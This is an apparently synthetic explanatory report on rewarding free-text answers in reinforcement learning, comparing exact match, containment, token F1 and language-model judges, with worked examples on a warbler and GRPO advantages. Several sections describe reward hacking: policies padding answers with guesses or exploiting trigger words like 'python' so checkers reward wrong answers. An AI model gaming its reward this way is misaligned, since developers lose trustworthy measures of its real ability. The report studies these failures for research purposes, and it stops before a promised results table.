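# How to reward free-text answers in reinforcement learning when many wordings are correct

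## Why is it hard to reward an answer that can be worded many ways?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving each of its attempts a numerical score, called a reward, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it late in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after a model has learned to write by predicting text.

In mathematics and programming, the reward is fairly easy to compute. A short program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wording can cause problems even here. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, notes that a program that compares characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are the same number.

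The problem is much worse in ordinary language. A date can be written in several ways, a bird can have several correct names, and a news story has many acceptable summaries. Training a model on such answers requires an automatic way to decide whether two wordings give the same answer.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*. One round of training goes like this:

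1. The policy receives a prompt, such as a question, or a photograph with the instruction to name what it shows.
2. The policy writes several answers to that prompt. Each one is a *rollout*. Rollouts differ because a language model picks its next word partly at random.
3. A *checker* compares each rollout with the *reference answer*, the correct answer stored with the prompt.
4. The checker returns a reward for each rollout, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for anything else.
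5. The training software adjusts the policy's internal numbers. As *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes it, this update makes rewarded answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

The loop then repeats with new prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran it for 10,400 steps to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for a total of more than five million graded answers. People cannot grade that fast, so the checker has to be software.

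During training, the policy has no access to the reference answer and learns only from the reward. A reward of 0 doesn't indicate whether the fact was wrong or only the wording differed from the reference.

How a reward turns into an update depends on the training method. The examples here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*:

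$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the $G$ rollouts in the group. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Training limits these changes by capping how much any one update can gain from moving the policy and by penalizing drift from an earlier copy of the model.

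When the reward comes only at the end of an answer, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. So if the policy writes a page of reasoning before naming a bird, and the checker rejects the name, the update makes the whole page less likely, including any sound reasoning.

### The warbler example

Suppose a photograph shows a golden-winged warbler, a small North American songbird, and the reference answer is "golden-winged warbler". The policy produces four rollouts: "golden-winged warbler"; "Vermivora chrysoptera", the scientific name of the same species; "warbler", which is true but vague; and "blue-winged warbler", a close relative but the wrong species. The example comes from *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, in which Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,000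 bird photographs and used this species to explain their grading categories.

The simplest checker is exact match. It pays 1 if the rollout equals the reference after light clean-up of the text, such as ignoring capital letters, and 0 otherwise. The four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is 0.433 if one averages the squared deviations over all $G$ rollouts, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, does. The advantage of the matching answer is then 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Dividing by $G - 1$ instead gives +1.5 and −0.5, which changes nothing important.)

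A checker that rewards matching meaning would score the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Rollout | Exact match: reward | Exact match: advantage | Same meaning: reward | Same meaning: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden-winged warbler | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Vermivora chrysoptera | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| warbler | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
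| blue-winged warbler | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Exact match penalizes a perfect synonym as much as the wrong species. Compared with the meaning-based reward, it also penalizes the wrong answer, "blue-winged warbler", less and reinforces the one approved wording more.

If all four rollouts instead say "Vermivora chrysoptera", exact match gives each one a reward of 0, even though the Latin name is correct. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The update depends on the spread of rewards inside a group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, so a group with equal scores contributes almost nothing, whether its answers are right or wrong.

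Comparing spelling more loosely would not help when the reference answer is "golden-winged warbler". The wrong answer "blue-winged warbler" shares most of its letters with the reference, while the correct scientific name, "Vermivora chrysoptera", shares no words with it. The correct wordings are also hard to list, because they include the name without its hyphen, the French "paruline à ailes dorées", and arguably "Motacilla chrysoptera", the name Linnaeus gave the species in 1766.

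### How an answer can relate to its reference

The meaning-based reward in the example pays nothing for "warbler", although the bird is a warbler. Whether a broader name deserves partial credit is a question for later, but it shows that "same" and "not same" do not cover the possibilities. Researchers who grade free text have ended up with longer lists. Angheben and colleagues sort answers into six categories. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, use a similar scheme for short factual answers. The two line up roughly like this:

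| Relation to "golden-winged warbler" | Example answer | Angheben and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Vermivora chrysoptera | specific | equivalent |
| Broader | warbler, bird | less specific, generic | coarser |
| Narrower | male golden-winged warbler | more specific | more specific |
| Different | blue-winged warbler | wrong | different |
| Several guesses | golden-winged or blue-winged warbler | wrong | several candidates |
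| No answer | I don't know | abstain | no substantive answer |

Feng and colleagues add a "partial" category for answers that supply some of several requested items.

Accepting an answer narrower than the reference is not entirely safe, because the answer makes a claim that the reference cannot confirm. If the reference is "dog" and the policy answers "samoyed", the judge in Angheben and colleagues' system should classify that as "more specific". But the judge receives only the two labels, not the photograph, so "husky" would pass just as well, whatever breed is in the picture.

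Graders disagree most about answers that give several guesses. Angheben and colleagues count "robin or cardinal" as wrong when the reference is "bird", even though both are birds. Feng and colleagues start such answers at 0.25 out of 1. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions, allows an answer to mention several candidates as long as it finally commits to one, which the grader then judges. An answer that never commits counts as not attempted, because Haas, Yona and colleagues say that listing possible guesses should bring no benefit. This matters more in training than in testing, because a policy can learn to add guesses if doing so raises its reward. In this report, *padding* means adding words or guesses to an answer so that one of them matches the reference.

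### Short facts, class names and summaries

These relations do not carry the same weight in every task.

The question usually determines how much detail a short factual answer needs. Haas and colleagues accept "San Francisco" where the reference reads "San Francisco, California", because the question asked for a city. For a question about the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters marry, they accept either "Season 7, Episode 20" or "White Wedding", which have no words in common. For numbers, someone had to choose how much error to allow for each type of question. The reference for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the grader accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, while small counts have to be exact.

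The question "what is this?" does not specify how detailed the answer should be. "Bird", "warbler" and "golden-winged warbler" can all be correct for the same photograph. Exact match would work if the policy could copy a label from a fixed list, but Angheben and colleagues study the open-world version of the task, which has no such list. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained for the task, to name cars and aircraft, nearly 75% of its answers were correct but much too general, and only about 8% were wrong.

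Longer descriptions and summaries are even harder to reward because one text makes many statements. Some may match the reference, some may be vaguer than it, one may be false, and a good summary may include a point that the reference leaves out. No single row of the table above describes the whole text. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward mathematics and code, but for general prompts it used reward models, which are neural networks that learn to score answers from examples of better and worse ones. Another option is a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that a language model checks the text against. This adds another source of error because, as Gupta and Joshi observe, the criteria themselves can be badly chosen, even if the model correctly judges whether a text meets them.

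### Checker errors and reward hacking

A checker can make two kinds of errors. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker rewards, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects, like "Vermivora chrysoptera" under exact match. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

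Feng and colleagues tested two matching rules on 141 answers from two language models, of which human annotators judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Neither model had been trained to satisfy the looser rule, however. Training a policy with that rule would reward any wrong answers it accepts, so the policy could learn to produce more of them.

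Some of these errors come from the references themselves, not from how wording is compared. In a larger collection, the existing labels recorded only whether an answer agreed with the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect there were factually correct, because the references were incomplete or out of date. Even a checker that judged meaning perfectly would reject those answers if it had only the reference to compare them with.

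Both definitions also depend on what the designer wants. Rejecting "warbler" is right if the aim is the exact species, but it is a false negative if any true name will do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes the true objective, $r^\star$, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy used in training, $\tilde{r}$. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is about the gap between them.

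*Reward hacking* occurs when training widens that gap: the policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the task the reward stands for. Definitions differ on how much harm this requires. Wang and colleagues require performance on the true objective to get worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing models for safety, requires only that the gain come from omissions or artifacts in the measure rather than from the intended improvement. In the warbler example, a policy that learns to drop Latin names will score higher on exact match but know no more about birds. This is mostly harmless and meets only the broader definition. If the checker looks for the reference anywhere in the answer, a policy can instead learn to list every warbler in North America. Its reward rises while it gets worse at naming birds, which meets both definitions.

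A false positive is a single error by the checker, but many of them can teach the model to hack the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives, though the amount of damage depends on the kind of error. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it found them open to reward hacking in large training runs. It could use fixed rules instead because a program could check the answers to those tasks. With free text, however, fixed rules reject correct answers such as "Vermivora chrysoptera".

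### The main checkers

Four kinds of checker are most common. Exact match rewards only the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. A synonym list stores several accepted wordings for each answer and rewards a match with any of them. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn the answer and the reference into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and bases the reward on how close the two vectors are, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A *judge* is a language model that reads the rollout alongside the reference and returns a verdict. It may well recognize a bird's Latin name as a correct answer, but it is also a neural network, and a policy can learn to trigger its mistakes.

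## What do a checker's mistakes do to training?

Suppose a developer must choose between two checkers. Checker A rejects 40% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, which is close to the error rates of exact match in Feng and colleagues' test. Checker B rejects only 5% of correct answers but accepts 10% of wrong ones. B makes fewer errors overall if at least a quarter of the answers are correct. Whether it also gives the better reward depends on which wrong answers it accepts and whether the policy can learn to write more of them.

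### Random errors

Start with the simplest case, in which errors are random. The checker reaches the right verdict and then flips it with a fixed probability, whatever the answer looks like. Write $r^\star$ for the true reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the checker pays, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. A wrong answer then earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both:

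$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^\star] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, r^\star$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, that mean is about FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)$p$, and the subtraction leaves

$$J\,(r^\star - p), \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

The first term has dropped out because adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change how the answers compare with each other. This leaves the signal from a perfect checker multiplied by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is 0.60 for checker A and 0.85 for checker B.

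A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, correct and wrong answers earn rewards at the same rate, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When $J$ is below 0, wrong answers earn rewards more often than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

As El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the learning signal shrinks by exactly $J$ in a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. According to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the average advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. Here $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and $q$ is the share of rollouts that the checker rewards. For the two checkers, this gives:

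| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0% | 10% |
| $J$ | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Signal relative to a perfect checker, if half the rollouts are correct | 65% | 85% |
| Signal relative to a perfect checker, if one rollout in ten is correct | 76% | 66% |

So the policy usually learns faster with B, but it learns faster with A on questions it gets right less than about 17% of the time. Wrong answers are so common on those questions that even a low false-positive rate matters. When one rollout in ten is correct, almost half of B's rewards go to wrong answers.

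Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They checked each program with tests and then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. Training with the unaltered results raised this to 20.8%. The score reached 18.6% when $J$ was 0.7, rose only slightly to 13.4% when $J$ was 0, and fell to 0.16% when $J$ was −0.1.

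They also tested $J$ = 0.3 with each type of error alone. The model reached 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. The difference may arise because, according to the formula, the signal at this $J$ is about 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives on a problem that the model solves 13% of the time.

### Slower learning or a worse result?

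In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors slow training but don't lower the accuracy it eventually reaches, as long as $J$ is above zero. At a $J$ of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. Their experiments stopped after two passes through the problems, too early to show whether the runs with checker errors would have caught up.

The prediction also assumes training without GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both find that training with the penalty settles at a lower accuracy. A weaker reward signal can't pull the model as far from the earlier copy, however long training lasts.

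The same checker error rates can hurt one model much more than another. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two models of similar size on competition mathematics, using a checker with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. Llama-3.2-3B reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.8% under a perfect checker, while Qwen3-4B reached only 24.9%, compared with 52.2%. $J$ was 0.3 for both models, so it can't explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi suspect that some of the lost accuracy in these experiments was due to the training set-up, which left out the usual cap on each update. In a short test with the cap restored, accuracy with the faulty checker rose by about 6 points.

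The best-known evidence that errors do little harm comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, GRPO's predecessor. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Reversing 40% of rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, so the theory predicts some learning. Training failed when they reversed 50%, where $J$ is zero.

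Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

Lv and colleagues think that Qwen copes because even its wrong answers contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "First, I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it reached its length limit before giving an answer. This fits their explanation but makes the 72% less reassuring, because if a reward that ignores correctness does almost as well, the test is a poor measure of the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an even odder result for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers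 disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the model had seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their opening words.

Lv and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, which are closer to the free-text case. They trained three reward models, which picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then judged head-to-head comparisons between the resulting models. The model trained with the 85% reward model won by a net 4% of comparisons against the 75% version and about 25% against the 65% version. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the larger gap, because the 65% reward model also gave most answers similar scores.

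### Errors that hit a whole group

Training also depends on how errors are spread across the rollouts for one question. Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards for a question together, and argued that reversing them individually would only slow learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared both methods on Python problems, each with a 10% chance of reversal. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900 with a perfect checker, 0.891 when rewards were reversed together and 0.864 when they were reversed individually. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, but some of these figures come from only one or two training runs.

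Reversing all the rewards in a group and reversing single rewards are errors with the same $J$, but they don't train the model equally well. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 80% of its strength. Reversing a single reward changes how all the rollouts in the group compare, and dividing by the standard deviation distorts the comparison further.

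A wrong reference answer also affects a whole group, but it stays wrong every time the question comes up. If the policy never writes the wrong reference, it only misses out on rewards. If the reference matches one of the policy's usual mistakes, training keeps rewarding that mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied this second case, using a model's own wrong answers as references. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of bad references grew, with no safe level. By contrast, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama models got worse starting at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

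### Errors the policy can trigger

The errors that free-text checkers make are usually systematic rather than random, meaning that they depend on the question or the answer. For example, if the reference answer is "golden-winged warbler", exact match rejects the bird's scientific name, "Vermivora chrysoptera", every time. A policy can learn to avoid correct answers that the checker rejects, or to give wrong answers that it accepts (false positives).

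In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it does. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker exists, and added one kind of error to it at a time. For example, one altered checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". They trained two models for up to 500 steps with each checker and then gave them 500 new sums. The table shows pass@1, the share of single attempts that were correct.

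| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
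| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen scored 3.4 points lower when the checker used in training accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The model could barely add after training with a checker that accepted every answer containing "python".

The two trigger words did such different damage because the models wrote different things around them. With "Certainly", they opened with the word, then mostly worked through the sum properly. Every answer soon earned a reward, so rewards within a group no longer differed and learning stalled. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Training rewarded this habit, and they stopped doing the arithmetic.

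To predict which way a trigger will go, Egashira and colleagues calculate its *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would get from a perfect checker, and average them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^\star(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^\star$ is the advantage under the perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" was common at the start and tended to appear in worse answers. With that trigger, the model began repeating its instructions, and only 2% of its final answers were correct. "To the result" was also common but tended to appear in better answers, and accuracy stalled at 68%. "Let me verify" tended to appear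 in worse answers but was rarer. The model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy, close to normal.

You can't tell any of this from the checker's error rate before training. In another experiment, the checker accepted numbers that were slightly too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that it accepted errors on one side only. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it went worse, possibly because it pushed the models to guess consistently high or low.

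Checker B's false-positive rate can therefore rise above its initial 10% during training. Suppose the wrong answers it accepts are all lists of guesses. If the policy learns to answer with lists, the false-positive rate climbs, and $J$ falls to zero when that rate reaches 95%. Real judges have similar weaknesses, and some reward empty or formulaic answers.

A policy may never find a weakness, though. When Egashira and colleagues started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect. Their original models also didn't exploit the word when it earned a reward only half the time. Weaknesses in real checkers can also do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a set of programming tests that let some faulty programs through. The flaws in the tests raised the reward during training by 8.37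 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

Systematic false negatives, the kind that checker A makes, did much less damage in these experiments. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Almost no correct answer earned a reward at first, so $J$ began close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual, though later. OLMo instead learned an easier trick, confusing the language detector by repeating English words. A policy trained with exact match can adapt similarly by learning the wording that the references use. It can't do this if it never produces an acceptable wording, and it learns nothing about a topic if the checker rejects every answer on it.

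### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They say random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger stall progress or cause collapse. Errors the policy cannot trigger either gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm. This also explains an apparent contradiction. Plesner and colleagues, who found imperfect checkers good enough, mostly used random reversals, whereas *Noisy Data is Destructive* used wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes.

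But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single training run, or from one policy paired with one judge. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random starting points and on a model with 32 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. But they planted the triggers themselves, and their tasks were sums, which have only one right answer. With free text, researchers don't know in advance which wrong answers a checker will accept.

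## How well does exact match work as a reward?

Exact match almost never rewards a wrong answer, but how many correct answers it rejects depends heavily on how the policy words them.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used exact match to train models that answer factual questions with the help of a search engine. They rewarded only the final answer. A reward of this kind takes four steps:

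1. *Extract the answer.* The Search-R1 prompt tells the policy to put its final answer between two tags, without explanation. The program ignores everything outside them, including the reasoning and the search results.
2. *Clean up the text.* In the code that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, publishes for this purpose, the program changes capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation, removes "a", "an" and "the", and closes up extra spaces. It does the same to the reference.
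3. *Compare.* The reward is 1 if the two strings are now identical and 0 otherwise.
4. *Repeat if necessary.* If the question has several reference answers, the program keeps the best result.

Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the answer from a model's output can by itself shift scores on a mathematics test by up to 10 points. NVIDIA advises developers to use exact match only once extraction has reduced the output to a standard value, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

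A policy that omits the tags gets no reward, however good its answer is. Jin, Zeng and colleagues found that their models used the tags reliably without being rewarded for it. A follow-up by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, gave a small reward for correct formatting even when the answer was wrong. This raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions from 0.303 to 0.389. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model that already had such training fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.370. Too large a format reward also lowered accuracy.

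### Containment and token F1

Developers who find exact match too strict often try one of two looser rules. *Containment* pays 1 if the cleaned-up reference appears anywhere in the cleaned-up answer. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, write it as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

where $IN$ is the number of words that the answer and the reference share, $PN$ the number of words in the answer and $RN$ the number in the reference. This equals the harmonic mean of word precision ($IN/PN$) and word recall ($IN/RN$).

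In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a language model answered "early Polish state" when asked which other state had ruled Silesia. Suppose the reference is "Poland" and the policy writes "the early Polish state". Clean-up turns these into "poland" and "early polish state". The strings differ, the policy's answer doesn't contain the reference, and they share no words, so all three rules give a reward of 0.

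The looser rules do better when the policy adds a date to a correct name. "Dr. Socrates (1935)" becomes "dr socrates 1935", which contains the reference "dr socrates". The answer and the reference share two words, so token F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8.

| Answer | Reference | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the early Polish state | Poland | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr. Socrates (1935) | Dr. Socrates | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
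| Poland or Bohemia | Poland | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| golden winged warbler | golden-winged warbler | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| blue-winged warbler | golden-winged warbler | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the clean-up makes a correct answer score lower than the wrong species. The Hugging Face code deletes the hyphen without leaving a space, so the reference becomes "goldenwinged warbler". The correct answer without a hyphen then shares only "warbler" with the reference, and it loses to the wrong species because it is one word longer.

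Containment can accept wrong answers. If the program compares characters instead of whole words, it accepts "Nigeria" when the correct answer is "Niger". Even if it compares whole words, it accepts "It was never part of Poland" when the correct answer is "Poland".

Token F1 is a poor measure of how correct an answer is. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers that didn't exactly match their references. Most answers with an F1 of 0 were completely different from the reference, but above 0, the proportion of equivalent answers stayed similar as F1 rose. For example, "P is not equal to NP" scores more than 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different statement. F1 also gives 0 to some correct answers, such as "0.5–1.4 m" when the reference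 is "50–140 cm". GRPO would treat an answer scoring 0.6 as better than one scoring 0.3, but the ratings provide little evidence that it is.

### How often string rules reject correct answers

The raters in this study judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. This figure differs from the false-negative rate because it leaves out the correct answers that did match. Exact match rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers from three systems, based on the overall accuracy that Bulian and colleagues report under exact match and under human judgment. These rates are low partly because the systems copied their answers from a passage and each question had up to six references.

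Exact match did much worse when systems answered without a given passage. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked by hand how 12 systems answered 301 questions from a standard test. Exact match rejected roughly 22% to 31% of correct answers for ten systems built specifically for question answering, and 82% for InstructGPT, an early general-purpose language model from OpenAI. InstructGPT scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgment, mostly because its answers were long and the reference answers were short.

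Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as a reference, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another fifth answered questions with many possible answers, only some of which were in the references. Another 15% differed from the reference in level of detail, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or mistaken references. Cleaning up the text better before matching would fix some of the first group but few of the others. String matching underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points even on an older test whose references were hand-written search patterns that allow for variations in wording.

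These studies are a few years old and measured systems that nobody had trained on exact match. The closest recent evidence comes from mathematics and science, where rule-based checkers can recognize some equivalent expressions that exact match would reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on answers from four mathematics collections, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest collection. For example, they can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same.

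In general science, where answers vary more, one of these checkers accepted 47% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that checkers accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers in science, compared with 86% to 93% in mathematics. They also cite an audit for a system called TinyV, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

Small decisions in the software account for some of this. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of four configurations of common mathematics checkers on answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have been able to handle.

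Huang and colleagues also found that the rules rejected more correct answers as the models got stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated to compare. The rules can therefore reject more correct answers as a model improves during training.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests when trained with a rule checker alone, and 57.3% when training also used a small judge to review the answers the rules had rejected. In general science, the gap was 3.6 points. More training didn't close the mathematics gap. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, more training would have closed it if the checker's errors were random.

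### Progress that exact match misses

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, show how much exact match and correctness can diverge during training. They trained a policy on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, using rewards from a judge, also called SanSi, that had no access to the reference answers. They used exact match only to measure the results on 3,000 test questions, alongside grades from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did see the references.

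SanSi can process a question several times before deciding. The table compares a judge that processed each question eight times with a weaker judge that processed it once. The last row follows from the first two because Claude marked every exact match as correct.

| | Before training | After training, stronger judge | After training, weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded correct | 37.0% | 52.1% | 37.5% |
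| Exact match | 32.5% | 32.2% | 9.6% |
| Token F1 | 39.5% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Average answer length | 2.6 words | 3.6 words | 5.5 words |
| Correct answers that exact match rejects | 12% | 38% | 74% |

Training with the stronger judge raised the share of correct answers by 15 points, but exact match didn't change. The policy had learned to add details, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)". The share of answers that contained the reference plus other words rose from 2.0% to 17.5% over training. Claude graded 95.6% of these longer answers correct and only 1.2% as lists of guesses. With the weaker judge, exact match and token F1 both fell sharply, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

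Judged by exact match alone, the first run would have seemed to achieve nothing and the second to do serious damage. The results don't show what would have happened with exact match as the reward, but it would have strongly favored answers that left the date out.

### Padding, and the move to token F1

Containment would have accepted "Dr. Socrates (1935)", but it also rewards padding. Suppose that a policy gives Poland a 40% chance of being the reference answer, Austria 30% and Prussia 20%. It can name one country or list several. Its expected rewards are:

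| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Poland, Austria | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Poland, Austria, Prussia | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Under containment, every further guess raises the expected reward. Token F1 discourages long lists because each extra word lowers precision, but in this example two guesses still have a slightly higher expected reward than one. For one-word answers, adding a second guess raises the expected F1 whenever its probability of being correct is more than half that of the first.

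Sun and colleagues chose token F1 as the reward for ZeroSearch to stop the policy from padding its answers. In early experiments with a reward they call exact match, the policy tended to write very long answers, which increased the chance of including the correct one. This is puzzling because exact match gives no reward to a long answer that merely includes the reference, and Sun and colleagues' own evaluation defines exact match as equality with a reference after clean-up. The early reward was probably a form of containment, which rewards any answer that includes the reference. This result is good evidence against containment, but it doesn't show that padding can increase reward under strict exact match.

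*ReSearch* (2025), another project that trained models to use search, also used token F1, combined with a format reward for using the right tags and marking a final answer.

### Training on exact match and on F1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two rewards. They rebuilt the Search-R1 system, trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO, and tested them on seven sets of questions. Only the reward differed. The table shows average scores.

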